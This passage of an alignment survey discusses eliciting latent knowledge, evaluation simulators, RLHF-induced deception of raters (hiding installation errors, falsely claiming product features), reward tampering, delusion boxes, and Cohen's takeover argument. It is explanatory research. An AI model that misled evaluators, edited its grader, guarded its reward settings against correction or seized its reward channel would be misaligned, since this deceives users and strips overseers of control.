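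ARC's *ELK prize results* considers two worlds that look the same on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds because it works from the same observations, while the direct translator can give different answers. A person who sees only the camera footage can't tell which world she is in, so she can't label the cases that distinguish the two reporters.

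Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that training would find the direct translator anyway, since the predictor must already infer what is going on, but they did not rely on this. Under their method, a training strategy fails if someone can describe a possible situation, however unlikely, in which it produces a dishonest reporter.

### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl and colleagues (June 2026) made the problem precise with causal influence diagrams. These are networks of variables that represent the agent's decisions, its reward and facts about the environment. Arrows show which variables influence which others. An arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

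In the code example from the previous section, $Y$ is whether a piece of code is correct, $D$ is the agent's answer and $E$ is the engineer's verdict. The reward $U$ is 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. If the engineer could observe correctness directly, there would be an arrow from $Y$ to $E$. When the faults are subtle she can't, so there is no such arrow, and her verdict is her best guess from what she can see.

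Distribution shifts change the probabilities of some variables in the diagram, for example when code written to hide its faults replaces ordinary code. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that supplies a policy for every possible shift, and call it robustly capable if all those policies are optimal. Suppose the weather system's reward depends on the actual wind, and its wind gauge jams at zero. A robustly capable agent would estimate the wind from its other instruments and its general knowledge of the climate instead of answering "no wind".

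An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent has observed. A football referee can give an honest answer that is untrue for two reasons. He may lack information, as when his linesmen are right 99% of the time and he repeats one of their rare errors. He may also have the information but a bad model, as when his linesmen are always right but he disbelieves them because he wrongly thinks someone has bribed them.

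Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that rule out both failures. The agent's observations must settle the value of $Y$, and the agent must be capable enough. Capability enters through its regret $\delta$, the expected reward it gives up compared with the optimal policy. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that, in almost all environments of a certain type, an agent with low regret under every shift must have a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. If $y^*$ is the true answer and $o$ is what the agent observes, it follows that

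$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{agent}}(Y = y^* \mid o) \;\geq\; 1 - C\delta$$

for some constant $C$. Once $C\delta$ falls below one half, the true answer is the one the agent considers most probable, so honest answers and true answers are the same.

Designers usually cannot observe an agent's beliefs, so they cannot reward honesty itself. They can reward true answers wherever they can check them, and an agent rewarded this way does best by giving its best guess.

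### What follows from the evaluator's mistakes

Agents also have to answer questions that nobody can check. Under goal ambiguity (Definition 7 in the paper, described in the previous section), two objectives have the same optimal policies throughout training. Lemma 1 assumes that training is ambiguous in this way between the intended objective $U$ and a rival $\tilde U$, that under some later shift every optimal policy for $\tilde U$ is very bad for $U$, and that the training method might produce any agent that is optimal in training. Under these assumptions, the method might produce an agent that competently pursues $\tilde U$ after the shift.

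The proof uses an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for $U$ in training, so the method might produce it. After the shift, it does very badly as measured by $U$.

The two main theorems apply this reasoning to an evaluator who can be wrong. An evaluation simulator is a system that gives the answer the evaluator would accept, whether or not that answer is the system's best estimate. Christiano's human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is a person.

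Theorem 5.1 concerns an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. For example, the engineer might overlook 70% of the faults that appear only when two processes run at the same time. An agent that spots such a fault would match her verdict 70% of the time by answering "correct" and 30% of the time by answering "incorrect", so the optimal policy is to answer "correct". Every robustly capable agent therefore gives the dishonest answer, and an agent that remains optimal for the same reward under later shifts will continue to do so.

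If she overlooked only 30% of these faults, the honest answer would match her verdict 70% of the time and would be optimal. So a pattern in her mistakes makes a false answer optimal only if there is a recognisable kind of case in which she is more likely to accept the false answer than the true one.

In Theorem 5.2, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under a later shift, so "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator believes" have the same optimal policies throughout training. By Lemma 1, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce either the honest agent or the evaluation simulator.

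| Evaluator's mistakes | Agent that is optimal for the training reward |
|---|---|
| Learnable mistakes in training | Must be an evaluation simulator |
| Random mistakes in training, rarer than correct verdicts | Can still do best by answering honestly |
| No mistakes in training, some later | May be honest or an evaluation simulator |
| No mistakes anywhere | Honest answers match the evaluator's answers |

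Removing every error from the training labels therefore means that failure is no longer guaranteed, though it is still possible.

The guarantee in Theorem 5.1 also depends on exact optimality. If the hard faults occur in one program out of 1,000, an agent that answers honestly about them loses $0.4 \times 0.001 = 0.0004$ of average reward compared with the simulator. An incentive this small might never affect what a real network learns. But a network might also become a simulator without this incentive, for reasons the theorems do not address.

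### How much the premises assume

Theorem 5.2 depends mostly on its assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might output either one. Given that assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately. Actual training methods have inductive biases, and a bias towards honest answers would make the theorem inapplicable. But a designer would need evidence of that bias, and the theorem shows that flawless labels and flawless performance in training do not provide it. The claim that training will produce the honest agent because honesty is simpler or more natural contradicts the assumption of indifference, so it needs a separate defence.

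The impossibility result also assumes that feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour. Developers who could read an agent's beliefs from its internal computation could reward those beliefs as well as its behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this. They assume that developers can't yet read beliefs this way, which is a claim about current technology rather than a matter of logic.

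The paper also assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one variable. This sets aside the harder half of Wentworth's problem. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced ARC's contest, makes the weaker assumption that the human's model and the predictor's both reflect the same underlying reality and that some mapping between them exists. ARC nonetheless calls learning that mapping the core difficulty.

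Sharing variables makes the task easier, so the impossibility result is, if anything, stronger because it holds even then. The positive result, Theorem 4.1, depends more on shared variables. It equates honesty with truthfulness, but without shared variables it is unclear what an honest answer would be. For example, an agent whose model contained nothing like the human concept of theft would have no most probable answer to whether a theft took place.

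The results that rely on Richens and Everitt are also limited to agents whose answers affect nothing except their reward. A deployed assistant's answers change what people do, and so change the environment that later questions are about.

### Feedback from raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how this problem affects RLHF when a rater compares two courses of events after seeing only part of each. The rater forms a belief about what happened and prefers the one with the higher expected value according to that belief. Ordinary RLHF does not model this step, so it learns a reward for how good events look to the rater.

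They compare the policy that looks best with the policy that is best. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected value of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its expected value as it appears to the rater. The gap between the two is

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

where $\bar{E}^+$ is the average amount by which she overestimates what happened and $\bar{E}^-$ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Suppose that the best-looking policy isn't really the best, and the best policy isn't the best-looking. Then the best-looking one has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so its gap is larger. It must therefore increase her overestimation, reduce her underestimation, or do both.

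Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. In overjustification, correcting an underestimate reduces true value. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard she has worked and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

In their example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installs software and can add a command that suppresses error messages. The user sees only the log. Suppose that a failed installation is worth −1, a failure with hidden errors is worth −1.5 because it is harder to repair, and not trying is worth 0. If the log is empty, she may think there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried. She then values the empty log at $0.2 \times (-1.5) = -0.3$, which is better than the −1 she gives an honest error message. Her feedback favors hiding errors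 over reporting them as long as she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below two thirds.

Lang and colleagues also considered a designer who knows exactly how the rater forms her beliefs and allows for it. Her comparisons then reveal everything that matters about her preferences in some environments but not in others, even with unlimited data. For example, a successful installation produces the same log with or without the error-suppressing command, so her comparisons reveal only an average of the values she assigns to those two outcomes. A reward function that assigns a very high value to success with suppressed errors fits her feedback perfectly and favours the behaviour she would object to.

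The researchers tested ordinary RLHF and a version that modelled the rater's limited view on four small simulated cases. Ordinary RLHF found the optimal policy in none of them, and the modified version found it in three. Their theory predicted remaining ambiguity in one of those three, so they attributed that success to luck. All the raters were simulated and followed the assumed formula exactly, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real feedback has these effects.

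### Evidence from people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people rate a language model's work on two tasks. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers knew the correct answers to the questions and had an average of 34 tests per program, so they could check the raters' judgements.

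They started from two small models, Llama-2-7B for questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences collected by the website Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the way their raters checked code. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters and 0.49 between the raters and the full set of tests.

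The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge answers in three minutes each and 10 students to judge programs in ten minutes each. For 250 questions per task, the raters judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which model had produced them. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
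|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After training, the models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were hard to read but passed the raters' own tests. On programs, the raters spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they weren't taking less care. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong answers misled raters far less often, which suggests the flaws in the reward caused the effect.

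However, the raters were poor judges of the question-answering task from the start. Their error rate was over 40% on a question with two options, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found a more serious problem in the code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The reward models for the questions never received the passage, and the model in training received only a short piece of it. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they found that this piece was too short to settle the answer in about 86–88% of cases. When they repeated the training with the general reward, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

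Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%. When they restored the old truncation in the new setup, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They corrected only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. They also found milder truncation in the programming task, affecting roughly a third of the prompts.

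The criticism changes what the experiment is evidence for. The reward models were not given the passage, so they had no way to observe which answer was correct and could reward only arguments that sounded right. After training on this reward, the model's arguments sounded right, and people who did have the passage believed its wrong answers more often than before. But developers would normally give a reward model the text that a question is about, so the numbers in the table probably overstate the effect of ordinary RLHF on these tasks. The model also usually lacked the information to answer correctly, so the experiment mostly does not show the problem that worried Christiano and colleagues, in which a model has the correct answer but does not report it.

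*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that case. A customer in a simulated shop asks for a product with a particular feature. The assistant sees a record of each product's features, but the customer sees only the price. In 1,200 scenarios, the researchers varied whether the cheapest product's record listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or left it out. They used another language model to classify what the assistant, Llama-3-8b, claimed before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

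| What the assistant's record shows | Claims that the feature is present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not recorded | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, the assistant was given the relevant fact and usually told the customer the opposite. Liang and colleagues also measured the model's "belief" by asking it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recording the probability it gave each option. After RLHF, its claims to customers depended much less on this belief. They conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them. However, their measure of belief is itself based on the model's answers, so it might not match what the model represents internally.

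The results partly fit an evaluation simulator. A customer who sees only the price would be pleased to hear that the feature is present, whatever the record shows, so a perfect simulator of that customer would always say it is. The trained model said so 97.8% of the time when the record supported the claim and 67.9% of the time when the record contradicted it, so the truth still affected its answers somewhat. A general habit of saying encouraging things would explain these figures about as well as a model of what customers accept.

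It also matters who gives the feedback. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user approval has led deployed systems to mislead users. They are more doubtful that standard RLHF with paid annotators has the same effect, because annotators have time to check an answer and are not hoping to hear that a product has a particular feature.

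## Whether a learner can tell the reward from what it is about

A user who sees only the log will reward an assistant for whatever makes the log look good. An evaluator who knew everything would not have this problem, but her verdict would still have to reach the learner through a physical channel, such as a camera, a wire or a computer file, and the learner would receive only the channel's output.

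In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of that channel. The same year, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that such predictions rest on a mistake about what reward does in training. Both arguments could be right, because they mostly describe different kinds of learner.

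### A box, a camera and a number

The argument starts from a thought experiment that Cohen explains in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and a computer passes the result to a reinforcement-learning agent as its reward. Nobody can give the agent an accurate model of the whole world, so it has to learn from experience which actions raise the reward.

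One interviewer asked why the designers couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen answered that he had seen no convincing way to turn a sentence into a rule that chooses actions according to the sentence's meaning, though he didn't think it was impossible. Language models now follow instructions fairly well, but they learn this from training signals, so the same question applies to their training.

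Let $b_t$ be the number on the box at time $t$, $c_t$ the number the camera sees, and $r_t$ the reward. The agent could form either of two hypotheses:

$$\text{distal: } r_t = b_t \qquad\qquad \text{proximal: } r_t = c_t$$

"Distal" means further from the agent's own computation and "proximal" means closer to it. Other candidates include the signal in a particular wire. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, $b_t = c_t$ at every step and both hypotheses fit the agent's whole history, so the reward doesn't reveal which is right even though it tracks the state of the world perfectly.

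Now suppose the box displays 0.6 and the agent holds a sheet of paper with the number 1 in front of the camera. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because the equipment passes on whatever the camera records.

No experiment could show the agent that its reward depends on the box rather than on the camera's reading. To refute the proximal hypothesis, the agent would have to receive a reward that differed from the camera's reading. Someone could cause this by interfering with the wire behind the camera, but the result would favour a hypothesis about the wire, which is even closer to the agent. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

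A strong initial preference for the distal hypothesis only delays this. Suppose the agent starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the box, and gives each hypothesis a one-in-a-thousand chance of predicting the wrong number each time. Each test with the paper then shifts the odds towards the camera by a factor of at least 999. After two tests the hypotheses are about equally likely, and after a third the odds favour the camera by about a thousand to one.

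Another interviewer suggested including such cases in training and telling the agent that their rewards are invalid, for example by having the designers press a button whenever paper covers the camera. Cohen replied that a slightly longer proximal hypothesis would still fit, namely that the reward equals the camera's reading whenever nobody is pressing the button. Enough exclusions might make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that the agent never gives it significant weight, and he would like someone to find out whether this could work.

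Defining the reward as a function of the true state of the world, without the camera, can make it impossible to learn. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* examines problems where the reward depends on a state the agent can't perceive, and reports that they are in general unlearnable, even when the agent can't make irreversible mistakes. For example, an agent might have two levers, one of which feeds an animal behind a wall. The agent knows that it should feed the animal, but it sees the same blank wall whichever lever it pulls, so practice can't teach it which one to use. It needs some observation that depends on the animal, and then it could interfere with that observation.

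### From a hypothesis to interference

An agent could know that its reward depends on what the camera records and still not act on that knowledge. Cohen and colleagues need six assumptions to conclude that this knowledge leads to disaster.

Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does. This includes hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to work out what earns points.

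Under Assumption 2, the agent also plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. It should run a test that sacrifices little reward if the two hypotheses are comparably plausible and it has a long future ahead, but it shouldn't test if it considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely and cares only about the next five rewards. Cohen doesn't claim that every advanced agent must behave like this, since he has designed one that doesn't. His "pessimistic" agent maintains many models of the world and judges each course of action by the plausible model that predicts the worst result. It therefore rates anything radically new poorly, including experiments on its reward. He thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce such an agent by accident.

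Assumption 3 is that the agent has no very strong initial bias towards the distal hypothesis. Cohen expects this assumption to fail for a program that only plays chess, because the distal hypothesis, "Reward comes from winning", is far simpler than the proximal one, "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and gives me a reward when it records a win". But an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers can represent the proximal hypothesis with little added complexity.

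Assumption 4 is that testing the hypotheses costs little. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the agent's time horizon. Suppose the agent normally earns 0.6 per step, and would earn 1 per step if the proximal hypothesis were true and it controlled the reading. A test costs it one step's reward. If it gives the proximal hypothesis probability $p$ and cares about the next $T$ steps, the test is worthwhile when

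$$p \times 0.4 \times T > 0.6$$

With a horizon of five steps, $p$ has to exceed 30%, but with a million steps, 1.5 in a million is enough. The calculation ignores what the agent must give up to gain control, but it explains why Cohen considers short-sighted ("myopic") agents much safer.

The remaining assumptions are about power. Assumption 5 is that an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably secure control of its reward, if no theoretical argument rules this out. Cohen proposes an exception in which the agent can only display text to an operator who stays in a sealed room with it. The episode ends before the operator leaves, or immediately if anything threatens the seal, and the agent cares only about rewards within the episode.

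According to Assumption 6, a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that can be won. Here the game is over resources. Covering the camera wouldn't secure the reward for long, because people would notice and switch the agent off. Rewriting the memory cell that holds the reward, as one interviewer suggested, would fail for the same reason. The agent would therefore need to stop people from interfering, and it would never have a reason to stop strengthening its defences. If it could raise the probability of a million years of maximum reward from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$, it would do so, even if the necessary defence against comets used energy that people need to grow food.

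Cohen thinks guarding the agent with other AI systems wouldn't help much. Guards advanced enough to help would have the same incentive to control their own rewards, and the strongest agent could offer to do this for them if they didn't interfere. He and Hutter argued in The Decoder that humanity would probably not survive if someone deployed a reinforcement-learning agent of this kind.

Someone could accept the first four assumptions and still reject this conclusion, for example because they doubt that any agent could defeat everyone else. The argument is also hard to test on weaker systems, because it predicts that they would behave well. Cohen says that an agent unable to take over would do badly by tampering visibly, since people would shut it down.

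### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) studies agents that can control their own inputs. The agents resemble AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those generated by shorter programs. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers can use it to ask what a perfect planner would do.

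Ring and Orseau placed a "delusion box" between the agent and its surroundings. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program $d_t$ for the box. If the surroundings send out the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but an agent that receives its reward as part of its observations can program the box to output a reward of 1 forever.

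When is this worth doing? Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P \times 1$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P) \times 1$, which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The first amount is larger when

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

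An agent that earns 0.5 on average should therefore use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, while an agent that earns 0.9 on average needs to be about 91% sure.

The problem also arises without rewards. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a goal defined by its observations would also use the box, since the box can often produce the required observations sooner than the agent could get them by doing the real work. An agent that tries to predict its next observation would program the box to output something predictable. Only their fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, has a reason to leave the box alone, because it gains by ruling out possible environments and learns little from signals it made up itself. These arguments are mostly informal, and the one about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an ideal version that already knows its environment.

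They then let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the optimal reward-seeking agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only goal was to preserve its code, because the box guaranteed full reward as long as the code survived. This behaviour anticipates the defences in Cohen's argument.

The reward-seeking agent in this model doesn't need to work out what its reward means, because its utility is the number it receives. Cohen and colleagues explain how an agent could start with a reasonable guess about the outside world and then abandon it after experimenting.

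### When tampering pays

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) used causal influence diagrams to work out which agents gain by tampering. They distinguish changing the reward function itself, as a coding agent does if it rewrites its grader, from corrupting the information that the function receives, as with the paper over the camera. A program that stores the expected outputs exploits a poor reward function without changing the function or corrupting its inputs.

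For an agent to have an instrumental reason to influence something, that thing must lie on a chain of causes running from one of the agent's actions to its reward. Write $\Theta_t$ for the settings of the reward function at time $t$, $S_t$ for the state of the world, $A_t$ for the action and $R_t$ for the reward. The designer hopes that the agent will work through the first of these chains, but in many environments the second exists as well:

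$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

Tampering with $\Theta_2$ can be a means to reward only if the diagram has a chain through $\Theta_2$. Even then, whether tampering increases reward depends on the numerical values.

The running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One setting determines whether each rock counts for +1 or −1, and another does the same for diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but at first rocks count for +1 and diamonds for −1. The user corrects the settings if the agent passes her square. The agent can flip either setting itself by standing on a particular square. An ordinary agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both to +1 and push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

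One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to judge predicted futures by the reward function it has now. At time $k$, it replaces the first of these sums with the second:

$$\sum_{t > k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t > k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Changing the settings no longer makes the future look better, because the agent doesn't use the changed settings to judge it. However, if the agent realises that its later actions will follow its later settings, it has a reason to protect the present ones. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that plans as if its current settings would govern all its future actions. This agent has no reason to seek or resist a change, so it doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. It also won't protect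 a good reward function from accidental damage.

These results require the reward function to be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect the function, an agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on the later settings themselves.

A second approach treats the user's feedback as evidence about a reward function in her head, which the agent cannot alter. Forged feedback is useless to such an agent because it carries no information about what she wants. The agent would therefore treat the paper in front of the camera as a source of false readings. But it can do this only because the designer has specified how feedback relates to what the user wants. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn this relationship from data, since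 it never observes the intended reward. Unlike Cohen's agent, which has to work out what the reading is about, this agent relies on the designer's specification and will misread the user if that specification is wrong.

The agent could instead predict which reward function the user would have set if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and pursue that function. It then gains nothing by manipulating her, but it may also ignore a genuine correction that she would not have made under the harmless policy.

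The most promising remedy for corrupted inputs is probably to base the reward on the agent's beliefs instead of its raw observations, as Bill Hibbard suggested. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera lens knows that it has done so, so its belief about where the diamonds are doesn't change, and neither does its reward. The reward function then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A reward function that takes the whole history of observations and actions as input could also avoid the problem by rewarding only a sequence of actions known to complete the task, but a designer who could write down that sequence would have little need to train an agent.

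Everitt and colleagues describe agents that maximise the quantity their designers chose. Their diagrams don't show whether training with rewards produces such agents.

### Whether training can aim beyond the senses

In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, claims that nobody knows how to use loss functions, sensory inputs and rewards to point a system's goals at particular things in its environment. In his view, the training people know how to design can target only fairly shallow functions of sense data and reward. For any such function, he adds, some possible world produces the right sense data, such as a normal-looking webcam image, but is deadly to the people in it.

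Turner replies that people are a counterexample. A genome can't contain a description of a particular person's dog. It builds senses, a reward system and a brain that learns, but many people come to care about the dog itself. Most owners would refuse a drug that made them believe their dog was happy while it starved. So a learner that receives only sense data and internal rewards can acquire goals about things in the outside world.

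Yudkowsky had already accepted that this process gives people goals about the outside world, and that it could do the same to an AI by accident. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a designer can control which goals it produces. Turner's example shows that the process can produce such goals, but not how a designer could choose them.

People may also be a poor model for reinforcement learning. Cohen objects that many human drives are innate, for example sexual attraction, which most people feel before any sexual experience has rewarded it. If the genome favours certain goals, human concern for the outside world comes partly from a built-in inductive bias, and an artificial network might have a different one. Still, the example shows that a learner whose signal can't distinguish the world from a picture of the world won't necessarily end up caring about the picture.

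### Reward as reinforcement

The interviewers on Hear This Idea also raised the objection in Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022). Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. He thinks training won't usually produce agents whose main aim is reward, because of how the update rule works.

In the policy gradient, the reward only multiplies the change to the weights. It isn't part of the state from which the policy chooses an action, unless the designer includes it there. On this account, reward strengthens whichever computations led to the rewarded action, rather than serving as evidence from which the policy infers its goal.

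Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the updates strengthen those computations. Later the robot learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has made pressing the button a goal. If the robot already aims to put rubbish away, it has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it could change that aim and leave the rubbish on the floor.

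Turner argues that selecting for high reward does not particularly favour agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things. This is another case of goal ambiguity, with reward itself as one of the candidate goals. He also points to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly pursue other things.

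Textbook theorems show that some algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward if the learner explores thoroughly enough to find out what every action leads to. A person who explored that thoroughly would try every addictive drug, and a robot would soon wreck itself. Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to real training.

He later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly instead of learning a model of the environment and planning with it. He accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward but doubts that anything people train resembles AIXI.

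Within that scope the argument is strong, but the protection it describes depends on what the agent happens to try. A coding agent that never edits its grader's record can't receive reinforcement for doing so. If it does so by chance once in 100,000 attempts, a million attempts will include about ten edits. Each edit earns full reward, which makes further edits more likely. The agent could develop a firm habit of editing records without representing reward as a goal. Turner recommends keeping the button away from a system until the system can foresee what pressing it would do.

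Cohen thinks part of the dispute is about wording. He describes a chess program as believing that reward comes from winning, while others prefer to say it simply wants to win, and he thinks the two descriptions mean the same thing. The rest of the dispute is mainly about Assumption 3. Turner's account gives a reason to expect a strong bias towards the task, at least where the agent has never tampered. Cohen expects such a bias to disappear as agents become more capable, because an agent that dismisses hypotheses its experience hasn't ruled out will make serious mistakes in other work too.

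### Planners, learned planners and language models

Cohen's argument applies most directly to an agent that learns a model of the world, including how its reward arises, and searches for the actions that lead to the most reward. Even if such an agent has never tampered with its reward, it can predict the result of covering the camera, or of finding out what covering it would do. Turner's emphasis on past reinforcement therefore gives little reason to expect that this kind of agent won't tamper.

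But having a world model isn't enough to put an agent in this category. An agent that judges imagined futures by its present reward function, as Everitt and colleagues propose, gains nothing from tampering, even if it foresees the effects perfectly. Turner suspects that the important factor is how much of an agent's computation is search while it is acting. He doesn't expect reward-seeking from a tree search that relies on a trained network to evaluate positions.

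A world model can also matter during training, even if the finished policy never plans with it. Cohen uses this to answer the comparison with evolution. Evolution tests a trait only in lives that people lead, and sperm banks are too recent for it to have produced men who are desperate to donate. An algorithm with a good world model could simulate the sperm bank in advance and train the policy on it. It could also generate thousands of simulated cases in which doing the task and earning the reward require different actions, and reinforce whatever earned the reward. This would resolve much of the ambiguity between the task and the reward in favour of the reward.

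Planning can also develop inside a policy trained by a model-free algorithm, as in the agent that plays each unfamiliar video game 50 times. No fixed habit would do well, so training favours a network that tracks the score, predicts what will raise it and acts on that prediction. The policy then uses the score as evidence, even though the outer algorithm is an ordinary policy gradient. Cohen infers that an agent that succeeds across many kinds of task must be able to optimise reward deliberately, and that this strategy would be useful to it elsewhere too.

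The first half of the inference seems right, but the second half is much less certain. A person can work out that a drug would be intensely rewarding and refuse it for that reason. An agent might likewise track the score in games because the score indicates success there, and ignore a reward that no longer indicated success at its task. Cohen answers that the deeper motive makes no difference as long as the agent is pursuing reward. This works for situations in which the agent does pursue reward, but the dispute is about how wide that range of situations is.

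Cohen's experiments also require the agent to keep receiving reward. If nobody was still rewarding the CoinRun agent when it ran past the coin, it couldn't have discovered its mistake. Cohen expects a competent agent in that position to try the more plausible goal first and switch if no reward arrives. He also expects agents that receive no reward after training to be of limited use for some tasks. Developers who stop the learning before deployment prevent these experiments, but the agent keeps whatever goal it has already learned.

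Neither argument fully applies to language models. Developers usually train them with policy gradients, which puts them within Turner's stated scope. But he originally assumed that a learner early in training would have no particular reason to think about reward. He compared it to a robot that works in a blue room and might just as well form thoughts about blue walls. A language model starts reinforcement learning after reading text that includes explanations of reinforcement learning, graders and reward. Thoughts such as "this will pass the grader" may therefore be available from the first update, and if they help produce rewarded answers, the update can strengthen them. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had not understood this when he wrote the essay. He now accepts that RLHF may reinforce such thoughts and considers the question empirical.

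Cohen's argument doesn't settle the question either. A deployed language model usually has fixed weights and receives no reward, so it can't run the test in that argument, which is to hold up a sheet of paper and see what reward comes back. It can still estimate what a grader would have rewarded. Whether it acts on that estimate or on the task depends on how its training generalised from cases where both called for the same behaviour.

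## How signal and purpose come apart under optimisation

A designer can check a training signal by comparing the scores of a random sample of a model's outputs with an expert's judgement. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more common, including kinds that were too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose that, before training, one in a million of a coding agent's programs exploits a flaw in the grader and so scores higher than any program that doesn't. A sample of 1,000 programs has a 0.1% chance of including one, so the designer will almost certainly miss the flaw. But a search that generates ten million programs and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 99.995% chance of keeping a program that exploits it.

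The signal in this example tracks quality at least 99.9999% of the time on ordinary programs. After the search, the programs that matter are the ones it finds, and the signal fails on those. This kind of failure requires an error in the signal, however rare, whereas goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the signal is perfect.

### Goodhart's law and the best of a thousand

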